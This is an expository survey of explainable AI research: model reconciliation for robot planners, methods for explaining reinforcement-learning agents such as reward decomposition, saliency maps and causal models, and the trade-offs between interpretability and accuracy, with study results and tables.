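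Doing what people expect makes sense when the detour is small and communication is difficult, for example because the radio link is poor or the supervisor is busy with an emergency. Chakraborti and colleagues also suggest it for a robot whose software has just been updated. The robot could introduce its new abilities gradually and otherwise behave as before, to avoid alarming the people who work with it.

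Acting as an observer expects can also be very wasteful. In one of their simulated problems, a Mars rover only has to drive to a spot and take a picture. An observer with outdated beliefs about the rover expects it to collect and report soil and rock samples first, which would be unnecessary work. In the search-and-rescue maps they used for a user study, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, while the plans people expected cost 16 and needed none.

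The formula also treats each plan as if it were the last. The robot in the corridor example loses 1 unit every time it goes through A, but it loses 2 units only once if it tells the supervisor about the rubble. If it makes more than two trips, it loses less by explaining.

The more serious danger is that when the robot behaves as expected, it leaves a false belief in place. Each time the robot takes corridor A, the supervisor has more reason to trust the old map and might send a rescue team that way. The formula does not include this harm. It also omits the mental effort the listener needs to understand a plan or an explanation, which Chakraborti and colleagues list as future work.

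### What happened when people tried it

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the method in two small studies, using maps of a damaged building. In the first, students played the robot. Each saw the true map, a route and a teammate's faulty map, and had to mark changes on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available. Each student explained 12 routes.

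The 12 people who received only these instructions mostly corrected every difference between the maps. Another 10 were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the shortest complete ones. So people could find minimal explanations but did not prefer them without a reason to be brief. This does not fit well with Miller's finding that people select one or two causes. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that people corrected every difference because the maps had few differences and there was no time pressure.

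Most participants agreed that map corrections were necessary, but fewer thought they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the route's cost with that of particular alternatives. Some also left out corrections that a teammate could work out by watching. For example, a teammate who has seen the robot drive through a corridor they thought was blocked doesn't need to be told that it is open. Model reconciliation as defined in 2017 does not account for such inferences.

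In the second study, 27 people played the supervisor and judged whether the robot's routes were the best possible. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations were overwhelmingly right, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study.

People asked for explanations much less often when the robot took the route they expected, but they still asked about a third of the time. The route was the best one on their own map, so in theory there was nothing to explain. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which made people cautious, and partly to the difficulty of planning. Their method assumes that listeners can find the best plan as reliably as the robot can. A person who can't may need reassurance even when the robot's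 plan is the best one on that person's map.

The studies support only the claim that people can understand corrections to a map and use them to judge a route. They did not compare the method with other kinds of explanation, and the robot always knew exactly what was on the listener's map. The paper also bases its rates of requests for explanations on 447 cases, although 27 people with 12 maps each make 324.

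### The cost of finding the shortest explanation

A robot can always give a complete explanation by listing every difference between the two models, which takes time proportional to their size. Finding a short explanation is much harder. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, proved that deciding whether there is a complete explanation with exactly *k* corrections is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The program has to find a set of corrections and, for each candidate set, show that no better plan exists in the corrected model. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a multilayer network's decision is in the same complexity class for a similar reason.

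The first experiments, in 2017, showed how fast the work grows. In BlocksWorld, a standard test problem about stacking blocks, Chakraborti and colleagues varied the number of differences between the models and measured the search time in seconds:

| Stacking problem | 3 differences | 5 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 48.4 |
| Second | 18.2 | 109.4 | 600.1 | 6,849.9 |
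| Third | 4.7 | 15.4 | 23.3 | 264.2 |
| Fourth | 18.5 | 110.2 | 606.8 | 6,803.6 |

With 10 differences, two of the problems took almost two hours. The search did find much shorter explanations than a full list. In another test on BlocksWorld with 10 differences, two or three corrections were enough. But in a delivery logistics test, the shortest explanations contained four or all five of the differences, so the search shortened the list by at most one.

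A faster version replaced the full comparison with simple checks, such as whether the robot's plan works in the corrected model and whether the expected plan now fails. These checks don't guarantee a complete explanation. In two of the logistics problems, the faster version returned three corrections where a complete explanation needs five, so the listener could still have found a better plan.

Progress since then has been slow. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, report that most methods still search blindly through possible sets of corrections. They recast the task as a two-player game. The leader chooses some corrections and carries out the robot's plan in the corrected model. The follower wins if the plan fails or if it can find a shorter one. The corrections are a valid explanation if the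 follower cannot win, and existing programs for such games can search for them.

They tested this on 100 problems with five differences each and a 30-minute limit. The game and blind search both solved all 100. An earlier method based on logic solved 70, and a second new method, which treats the possible shorter plans as chance events, solved 18. The game was faster than blind search at stacking blocks, but on the largest air-travel problems it took about 330 seconds on average, compared with 37 to 50 for blind search. Sreedharan and Bercher think blind search did well because the shortest explanations typically contained only one to four corrections. If that is also true of real disagreements, the worst case may not matter much in practice, but the researchers created these differences by randomly changing the starting situation.

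A robot cannot always show that its plan is the best. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) deals with systems that combine separate steps with continuous change, such as a battery that drains as a robot moves, and no program can find the best plan for every such system. The paper also questions whether a plan has to be optimal before an agent can explain it. People often accept a plan that is good enough, and requiring only that would make many explanations shorter and easier to find.

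### When the agent does not know what the listener believes

The corridor example depends on the robot having a copy of the supervisor's map. Outside experiments, an agent rarely has anything like this, and even an accurate copy can become outdated. *On Model Reconciliation: How to Reconcile When Robot Does not Know Human's Model?* (2022) points out that people may change their minds without the robot noticing. It proposes that the robot work out its explanation through a dialogue with the listener.

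Another solution is to prepare for several possible listeners. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes earlier research on explanations that work for every model the listener might have. Suppose the robot is unsure whether its supervisor also believes, wrongly, that corridor B is closed. It can say both that A is blocked and that B is open, which works in either case but may tell the supervisor something they already knew. A robot that knows less about its listener has to cover more possibilities, so its explanation gets closer to listing everything.

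A third approach lets the listener supply the missing information by asking a contrastive question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats such a question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the supervisor asks why the robot didn't use corridor A, the robot makes a new plan that must use A and compares its cost of 9 with the original plan's cost of 8. The robot doesn't need a model of the supervisor, and it doesn't have to guess which alternative the supervisor has in mind. But the supervisor has to think of the right question, and the answer may not reveal where their two models differ. If the supervisor's map gives a cost of 5 for corridor A, they will probably want to know why the robot's cost is 9.

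Recent work uses language models to estimate what the listener believes. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the possibility that the robot, rather than the person, is mistaken. A conversation begins when the person interrupts the robot or does something that contradicts its expectations. A language model processes the conversation, and the system can then update either side's model. The robot's own model stays in a formal planning language, so an ordinary planner can still use it.

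*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a way for robots that help people with everyday tasks to explain themselves without an explicit model of the listener. The paper argues that users would find it cumbersome to describe everything they believe, and that sometimes they don't know the robot is unaware of an object in the room. Instead, a language model uses the user's question and the robot's records of objects and actions to predict where the user's beliefs differ from those records. The robot can then explain a disagreement about the state of the room as well as its choice of plan.

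This removes the least realistic assumption of the 2017 method, but also gives up its main guarantee, because a robot that has only a predicted difference, and no explicit model of its listener, can't test whether its plan looks best after the corrections. If the language model guesses wrong, the robot may truthfully correct a mistake the user never made and leave the real misunderstanding in place, and it will find out only if the user asks again.

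## Can an agent that learned by trial and error say why it acted?

A robot that plans its route has a model of the building and of the time or energy each route takes, so it can explain why it avoided a corridor. An agent trained by reinforcement learning often has no such model. It learns estimates of how good each action is in each situation, but not what makes one action better than another.

Many of these agents store their estimates as a Q-function. For a situation *s* and an action *a*, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes *a* now and follows its policy afterwards:

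*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount γ, a number slightly below 1 such as 0.99, makes distant rewards count for less. The agent takes the available action with the highest value.

If someone asks such an agent why it went left, it can truthfully answer that left was worth 7 and right was worth 5, but these numbers, called Q-values, don't explain why left was better. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing car that swerves. It may have swerved to get closer to the finish or to avoid an obstacle, and its Q-values don't show which. The paper also mentions an agent that learned the video game Dota 2 from a reward combining more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and wealth. Agents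 normally receive only the total, so they can't separate the quantities later.

### Splitting the reward

Juozapaitis and colleagues propose to keep the quantities apart from the start, a method called reward decomposition. A designer divides the reward into *n* kinds, and the agent learns a separate Q-function for each. The overall value is their sum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*)

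The agent still takes the action with the highest total, so its aim is the same as before. But it can now compare two actions kind by kind. Suppose a spacecraft that is trying to land can steer left or right, and has learned these values:

| Kind of reward | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Crash | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Landing | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | +2 |

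The agent steers left. Steering right would save fuel and probably lead to a better landing, but the agent expects it to carry a much higher risk of crashing.

With ten or more kinds of reward, a full comparison could overwhelm the listener, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a shorter one. Let Δᵢ be the difference for kind *i*, and let *d* be the sum of all the drawbacks of the chosen action, ignoring their minus signs. The shortest adequate reason is the smallest set *M* of advantages for which

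the sum of Δᵢ over *M* > *d*.

In the example, *d* = 1 + 2 = 3. The lower crash risk contributes 5, which alone outweighs both drawbacks combined, so it is the only advantage the agent has to mention. A similar rule picks out the most important drawback, which here is the landing. The agent can then explain that it steered left to avoid a crash, although steering right offered a better landing.

The program finds this set with almost no computation by adding the advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds *d*. This works because each kind of reward contributes separately to the total, as features do in a linear classifier.

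The explanation is contrastive, and it is faithful to how the agent chose, because the agent added up these same values to decide. However, it doesn't explain why the agent expects steering right to be dangerous. That expectation comes from the weights of a neural network and may be mistaken.

### What the agent has to learn

Reward decomposition makes extra work for both the designer and the agent. The designer has to divide the reward into kinds that mean something to people. This is easy for a spacecraft, but there is no obvious way to divide the reward for a chess program that is rewarded only for winning. The agent has to learn several Q-functions instead of one, although their networks can share some layers.

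Learning a separate Q-function for each kind of reward can produce misleading explanations if each one is trained as if the agent will pursue only that reward from then on. An earlier method, HRA, trains them this way. It split the reward to speed up learning, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that in a highway-driving simulation HRA learned about as well as an agent with a single reward.

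Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this goes wrong in a small grid world with gold bars and a treasure. Reaching the treasure ends the game. An HRA agent standing directly below the treasure walked into a wall instead, and kept doing so until time ran out, collecting neither gold nor treasure. Its gold function scored hitting the wall as if the agent would fetch the gold next, while its treasure function scored it as if the agent would take the treasure next. The total for hitting the wall therefore included both rewards.

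Their own method first finds the action *a*⁺ that has the highest total value in the next situation *s*′. It then updates every Q-function on the assumption that the agent will take that action:

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + α[*r*ᵢ + γ*Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*⁺)]

where *r*ᵢ is the reward of kind *i* and α controls how fast the agent learns. They prove that each function converges to its correct value if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every situation. The proof does not extend to neural networks, but in the grid world the networks' values came very close to the correct ones.

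The method also exposed a problem in a standard spacecraft-landing simulation. To guide the agent while it learns, the simulation gives it extra "shaping" rewards for things like slowing down or approaching the landing pad. The agent landed safely, but the decomposition showed that these rewards determined almost all its decisions, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. Like the old digitalis adviser in its treatment of myxedema, the agent did the right thing for a reason the designers hadn't intended.

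Separate values are less informative about agents in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. The separate values describe the critic, which trained the actor but does not choose the actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends decomposition to these agents to help developers.

Even correct values don't show when things will happen. If the agent loses 100 points for a crash and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a crash value of −6 could mean a 6% chance of crashing immediately or a 12% chance of crashing about 69 steps later. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) recovers the timing by having the agent learn to predict the sequence of outcomes that would follow each action. The agent can then give a fuller answer, but it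 has more to learn.

### Saliency maps

Reward decomposition doesn't show which parts of the situation mattered. Researchers often look for these with a saliency map, a heat map of the agent's input that highlights the regions with the most influence on its output. When the input is an image, one way to make the map is to blur a small region, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this across the whole image. Debrief similarly removed one fact at a time and reran the pilot's decision, but its facts already had a meaning, while someone has to interpret a patch of pixels.

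In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then made three claims of this kind themselves and tested them by changing the game itself:

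- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and can score well by opening a tunnel through them. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which seemed to support a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, its brightness changed, and moving the ball and paddle to match did not restore the pattern.
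- In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score, as if the agent used it as a guide. The researchers altered the score in four ways. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed.
- Also in Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to be brighter, which suggested that the agent watched for nearby threats. Measurements over 1,000 frames revealed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies had almost no effect.

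Changing the score in the Amidar test did affect how the agent played, so the test does not show that the map was wrong to highlight the score. But the map did not show how the agent used the score. Blurring also creates images the game could never produce, so the network's response to them may reveal little about how it normally behaves.

These results show that convincing interpretations can be wrong, which supports Atrey and colleagues' recommendation to use saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them. However, three claims about one type of agent in two games cannot establish how often such claims fail in general.

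A more recent approach replaces the heat map with Shapley values, which divide an effect among the features. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates a feature's influence on what the agent does, on the reward it obtains, and on the reward it is predicted to obtain. These influences can differ. For example, hiding a feature might make the agent take a different but equally good path, so the feature would affect the agent's behaviour but not its reward.

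### Which explanations helped people understand an agent?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared reward decomposition with saliency maps in a study of 124 people with no background in AI. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas. It used six neural networks, one for each kind of reward. One group saw only the game, another also saw saliency maps, a third saw the game with bars showing the separate reward values, and a fourth saw the game with both the maps and the bars.

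Participants went through 14 decisions. Each time, they predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (*p* = 0.005). The reward bars seem to have helped more than the saliency maps. People who saw bars did significantly better than those who did not (*p* = 0.012), but the difference for saliency maps was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086).

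Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties for attacking its own side, even though it avoided such attacks whenever it had another option. These predictions came from SARSA, a learning method that had estimated the value of a policy that still tried random actions. The agent had stopped trying random actions by the time people watched it. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn against using SARSA for explanation because its values describe the agent's behavior during training.

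Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and on some decisions every group did no better than guessing. On three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, which people could guess without help. Some of those with both explanations instead tried to take everything they had seen into account. Anderson and colleagues also recorded 17 cases of people with both explanations running out of time, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

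### Causal models of actions

Madumal, Miller and colleagues had more success with prediction in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019). They explain an agent's actions with a causal model of the game it plays. In their version of the strategy game StarCraft II, the agent has four actions and nine variables, such as its number of supply depots. A person draws a graph showing which variables affect which others under each action. While the agent trains, a separate program estimates the size of each effect from the agent's experience.

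Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The explainer answers in three steps:

1. It follows the graph from building a depot to the agent's goals, which are to destroy enemy units and buildings.
2. It does the same for building barracks, and uses the learned equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. In the example, these include having three supply depots.
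3. It compares the two cases and keeps only the differences. The agent has one depot, so the answer is that it needs more depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

This answer is contrastive and refers to a goal, as people prefer. But the agent did not use the graph to choose its action, so this is a reconstructive explanation. It can be checked by testing whether the causal model predicts the agent's next action. The model did so about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but in five standard test problems even the best version did so only 57% to 86% of the time.

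Fitting the equations took a few seconds at most, so the main difficulty is supplying the knowledge for the graph. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that having to do this by hand is a weakness. The number of equations can also grow quickly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) puts the number at one for every combination of action and variable, which would make 36 for this small version of StarCraft II.

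Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the agent and, except in the group without explanations, could ask why it had or had not taken an action. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips, earning 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know". The average scores out of 16 were:

| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
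| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People given the basic causal explanations did significantly better than those given no explanation or the list of variables. People given the more detailed version did not, which fits Anderson and colleagues' finding that extra information can get in the way. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people without explanations learned very little from watching. None of the explanations significantly affected trust.

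The two studies differ in too many ways to show that causal explanations are better than reward bars. In Madumal and colleagues' study, participants could choose their questions, and half the clips they had to predict involved a causal chain they had already seen. Still, the study shows that an explanation can improve people's predictions even if it comes from a model the agent never used.

### Rationales learned from players

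Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, relied even less on the agent's own computation. They asked 60 people to play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The game paused after each move while the player explained it aloud. This produced more than 2,000 examples. The researchers used them to train a neural network to turn a game position and a move into a sentence a player might have said. For a step forward, it might write that the path was clear.

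The method is fast and works with any agent whose positions and moves a program can record. It also requires separate training data, since the agent doesn't learn to talk like a player from its rewards. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision-making. The sentences it produces are rationalisations, though they avoid that word because it suggests making excuses.

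In their first study, 128 people rated generated sentences for five moves. They judged how human and how understandable the sentences were, whether they justified the move, and how much confidence they inspired, but did not have to predict what the frog would do next. The generated sentences were rated above sentences chosen at random from the players' explanations, but below the best human ones.

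A second study compared two versions of the generator. One used only the squares around the frog, which are all an agent needs to learn to play well. The other used the whole board and wrote longer, more strategic sentences. Of the 65 participants, 48 had more confidence in the frog when they read the whole-board version, while 15 preferred the other. Some thought the whole-board version showed the frog planning ahead.

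Both versions accompanied the same moves, so this impression of foresight came entirely from the wording. Ehsan and colleagues had taken the moves from human players, not from an artificial agent. The ratings are therefore evidence that the sentences are plausible, but not that they would help someone understand a learned policy. A whole-board sentence could cite a distant truck that an agent with a narrower view could not detect.

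### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still regularly use reward decomposition. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a review, puts it first among its methods for explaining reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several projects that combine it with other kinds of explanation. Researchers have also tried replacing a learned policy with one that people can read, which removes the need for a separate explainer but can affect performance.

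Language models now do some of the work of explaining these agents' decisions. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the code for an agent's reward and has it split the reward into named parts, which designers previously did themselves. An engineer can check that the parts add up to the original reward, but someone still has to judge whether the names describe them accurately. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), a language model has access to a robot's estimated value for each part of the reward, so it can base its explanations on those estimates.

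*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a new method, in which a language model explains another agent's behavior, helps people predict that agent's actions. Participants watched part of a run and predicted the next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the new method's explanations as with no explanation or either of two simpler kinds. The study found no significant difference between these explanations and ones written by human experts, though this does not prove they are equally good.

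This effect is much larger than those in the 2019 studies, but the tests were different. Anderson and colleagues' participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions, while these participants had just read an explanation of the behaviour they were predicting.

Asking people to predict an agent's next action is also a narrow test. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone could predict individual steps without understanding that goal. The test also rules out any explanation that mentions the next action, since that would give away the answer. The paper suggests asking people to identify the agent's goal as well, but then the explanation cannot state the full goal either.

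## Does having to explain make a system better or worse at its task?

To make a system explain itself, designers often have to change how it learns or decides, which can affect how well it does its job. Reward decomposition is a mild case, because the agent still adds the parts together and takes the action with the highest total. Other methods interfere more, by making the system base every decision on concepts that people can name, replacing a neural network with a readable copy, or making the system write its reasons before it answers.

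### Deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes each decision in two stages. One network predicts human-chosen concepts from the input, and another makes the decision from those predictions alone. A doctor using such a model can change one predicted concept and see whether the decision changes.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this on two tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten features that radiologists rate, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For bird photographs, it chose among 200 species using 112 yes/no attributes, such as whether the wing is black.

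The researchers trained the two networks in three ways. In the independent version, the deciding network learned from the correct concepts. In the sequential version, it learned from the other network's predictions of those concepts. In the joint version, both networks learned together, so the concepts could shift if that improved the final answer. For comparison, a standard network ignored the concepts, and a "multitask" network learned to predict them as an extra output but did not have to base its decision on them.

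| Model | Typical error in X-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Deciding through concepts made the X-ray grades slightly more accurate and the bird identifications less accurate, probably because of the choice of concepts. Radiologists use these ten features to assign the grade, so the features contain most of what the model needs. The bird attributes probably omit some details that help distinguish the 200 species. Koh and colleagues also gave all birds of a species the same attributes, whatever an individual photograph showed.

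They offer a simplified analysis of when a bottleneck should help. Suppose the answer depends on the input only through the concepts, and all the relationships are linear. Let *d* be the number of input features, *k* the number of concepts, and σ*ᴄ*² and σ*ʏ*² the amounts of random noise in the concepts and the answer. With enough training data, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

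((*k*/*d*)σ*ʏ*² + σ*ᴄ*²) / (σ*ʏ*² + σ*ᴄ*²).

With 1,000 input features, 10 concepts, σ*ʏ*² = 1 and σ*ᴄ*² = 0.1, this comes to 0.11/1.1, or one tenth. The concepts help because they identify the few aspects of the input that matter. But the analysis assumes that the concepts are sufficient, and that assumption seems to fail for the birds.

The bottleneck had other benefits. On the X-rays, the sequential version needed about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. Replacing two predicted concepts with the correct values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In another test, each bird species appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Several species share each attribute, so the model had seen the attributes against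 many backgrounds and relied less on the background. The researchers designed this test so that relying on backgrounds would cause errors, so it does not show how large the benefit would be in ordinary use.

A concept's name also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it as people do. The joint model passes a numerical score for each bird attribute to the deciding network, and a score can carry more information than a yes or no. When Koh and colleagues passed on probabilities instead, correcting the attributes worked better, but the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. An X-ray model trained with too little weight on predicting the concepts became slightly less accurate when it received the correct ones. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This finding relies on methods that interpret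 a network after training, which can themselves mislead.

The main expense is labelling. The 36,369 X-rays have ten ratings each, over 360,000 in total, and the 11,788 bird photographs have 112 attribute labels each, or about 1.3 million. Koh and colleagues give no price, but they point out that a doctor who is already looking at an X-ray can add a rating fairly cheaply, while a new X-ray requires another patient.

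Newer systems avoid most of this work. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes how models trained to match images with text have removed the need to label every image. These models can estimate how well a phrase like "black wing" fits a photograph, but the explanation then depends on whether they apply the phrase as a bird expert would.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A designer can also let a neural network learn a task without restrictions and afterwards train a more readable model to imitate it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this with a program called VIPER, which copies a learned policy into a decision tree:

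1. The network plays the game, and VIPER records each situation together with the network's action.
2. VIPER trains a tree on these records.
3. The tree plays, and VIPER records what the network would have done in the situations the tree gets into.
4. VIPER adds these records to the others, trains a new tree, and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the best tree.

VIPER gives the most weight to situations where a mistake would do the most harm. A situation's weight is the difference between the network's Q-values for the best and worst actions. If those values are 7 and −20, the weight is 27. If they are 7 and 6, the weight is 1, because the tree's choice hardly matters.

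On the video game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score of 21, while an older method without VIPER's weights needed 7,967 nodes. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart. For a simulated running robot, even a tree with 9,757 nodes scored slightly less than the network, 4,014 against 4,189. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from VIPER, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

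The Pong result also depended on the input. The original network learned from the pixels on the screen, but the tree received seven numbers describing meaningful features that someone had already extracted, including the ball's position and speed.

A tree of this size is still hard to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always list the tests that led to an action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Barceló and colleagues showed that the path may also include tests that made no difference.

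Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because other programs can check them. For a tree that played Pong, they measured how far a situation could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under 3 seconds per situation. The same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four situations, and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in every test game, but the checking program found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle could miss the ball. The researchers added one node to fix this and then proved that the tree never loses. Good performance had hidden the mistake, as it had hidden the myxedema error that XPLAIN exposed. However, the original network did not make this mistake, so copying its policy into a tree both introduced the error and made it possible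 to find.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a more readable model is not necessarily less accurate. She calls the opposite view, which many researchers hold, a myth. She criticises a well-known graph from DARPA, a US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The graph has no units and no data behind it.

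Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and test results. She says simple models often perform about as well as neural networks once such data is carefully prepared. She would therefore use a readable model from the start instead of having a second model explain an opaque one. If the second model disagrees with the original in 10% of cases, its explanations are wrong in those cases, and the user does not know which ones they are.

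Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the calculation secret. A program called CORELS produced three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

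CORELS chooses rules by making the following quantity as small as possible:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data.

Simple rules can also prevent mistakes when people use them. If clerks make an error in 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A model that needs only age, sex and previous offences leaves far fewer opportunities for error.

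The comparison does not show that three rules can match every opaque model. Rudin notes that COMPAS is not a machine learning model and might be readable if its owner published it. She cites other studies in which readable and conventional machine learning models predicted new arrests about equally well. But this could be because new arrests are hard to predict from the available data, which would leave a complex model little extra information to use.

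Rudin's experience with New York City's electrical grid suggests that readability can even improve accuracy. On a fixed dataset, algorithms for predicting failures differed by at most 1%. Because the researchers could understand the results, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how people had produced it. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The gain came from people acting on the explanations, so a system that nobody examined would not have benefited.

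She acknowledges that readable models take more effort to build. Someone has to define what counts as readable in the field, choose useful features and often solve a difficult optimisation problem. She argues that a flawed decision about someone's health or freedom would be worse than this extra effort.

Her argument is weaker where the system has to discover the relevant features itself. Rudin accepts that neural networks have large advantages in recognising images, though she thinks designers can build some forms of readability into them without losing accuracy. The bird results show that a particular set of named concepts can be too restrictive. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, suggest that some subjects may be irreducibly complex, in which case forcing a system to follow simple explanations could make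 it worse. They give the example of predicting protein structure, which people do not understand well enough to explain.

These positions are compatible because Rudin denies only that the trade-off is inevitable. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a completely opaque model. This is useful evidence about the medical, legal and engineering problems she has worked on, but much weaker evidence about an agent that learns from a camera.

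### Explaining before or after the answer

Whether a system decides or explains first also matters. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) tested this in *e-SNLI* with a task in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if a man is leaning over a pickup truck, it follows that he is touching a truck, and the explanation is that leaning over something involves touching it.

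Camburu and colleagues paid 6,325 online workers to add explanations to the dataset's 570,000 pairs of sentences, which already had correct answers. For each pair, the workers highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. A program detected stock phrases that only repeated the two sentences, and workers replaced the 11% of explanations that matched. In a sample of 1,000 final explanations, about 10% were still wrong or incomplete. The paper doesn't give a total cost. It reports an average of 860 explanations per worker, but that would total over 5 million, so the true average was probably nearer 100.

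A network trained only to choose the answer was right 84.01% of the time. A network trained to choose the answer and then write an explanation was right 83.96% of the time, so having to explain made essentially no difference to its accuracy. But when the researchers examined 80 of its correct answers, they judged only about 35% of the explanations to be correct.

In another design, one network wrote an explanation and a separate network chose the answer from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.6%, or 81.7% for a version that could refer back to individual words. Correct explanations became more common, at about 50% for the first version and 64% for the second. Explaining before answering was not the only cause of this improvement, because the researchers also trained the explaining network for that task alone.

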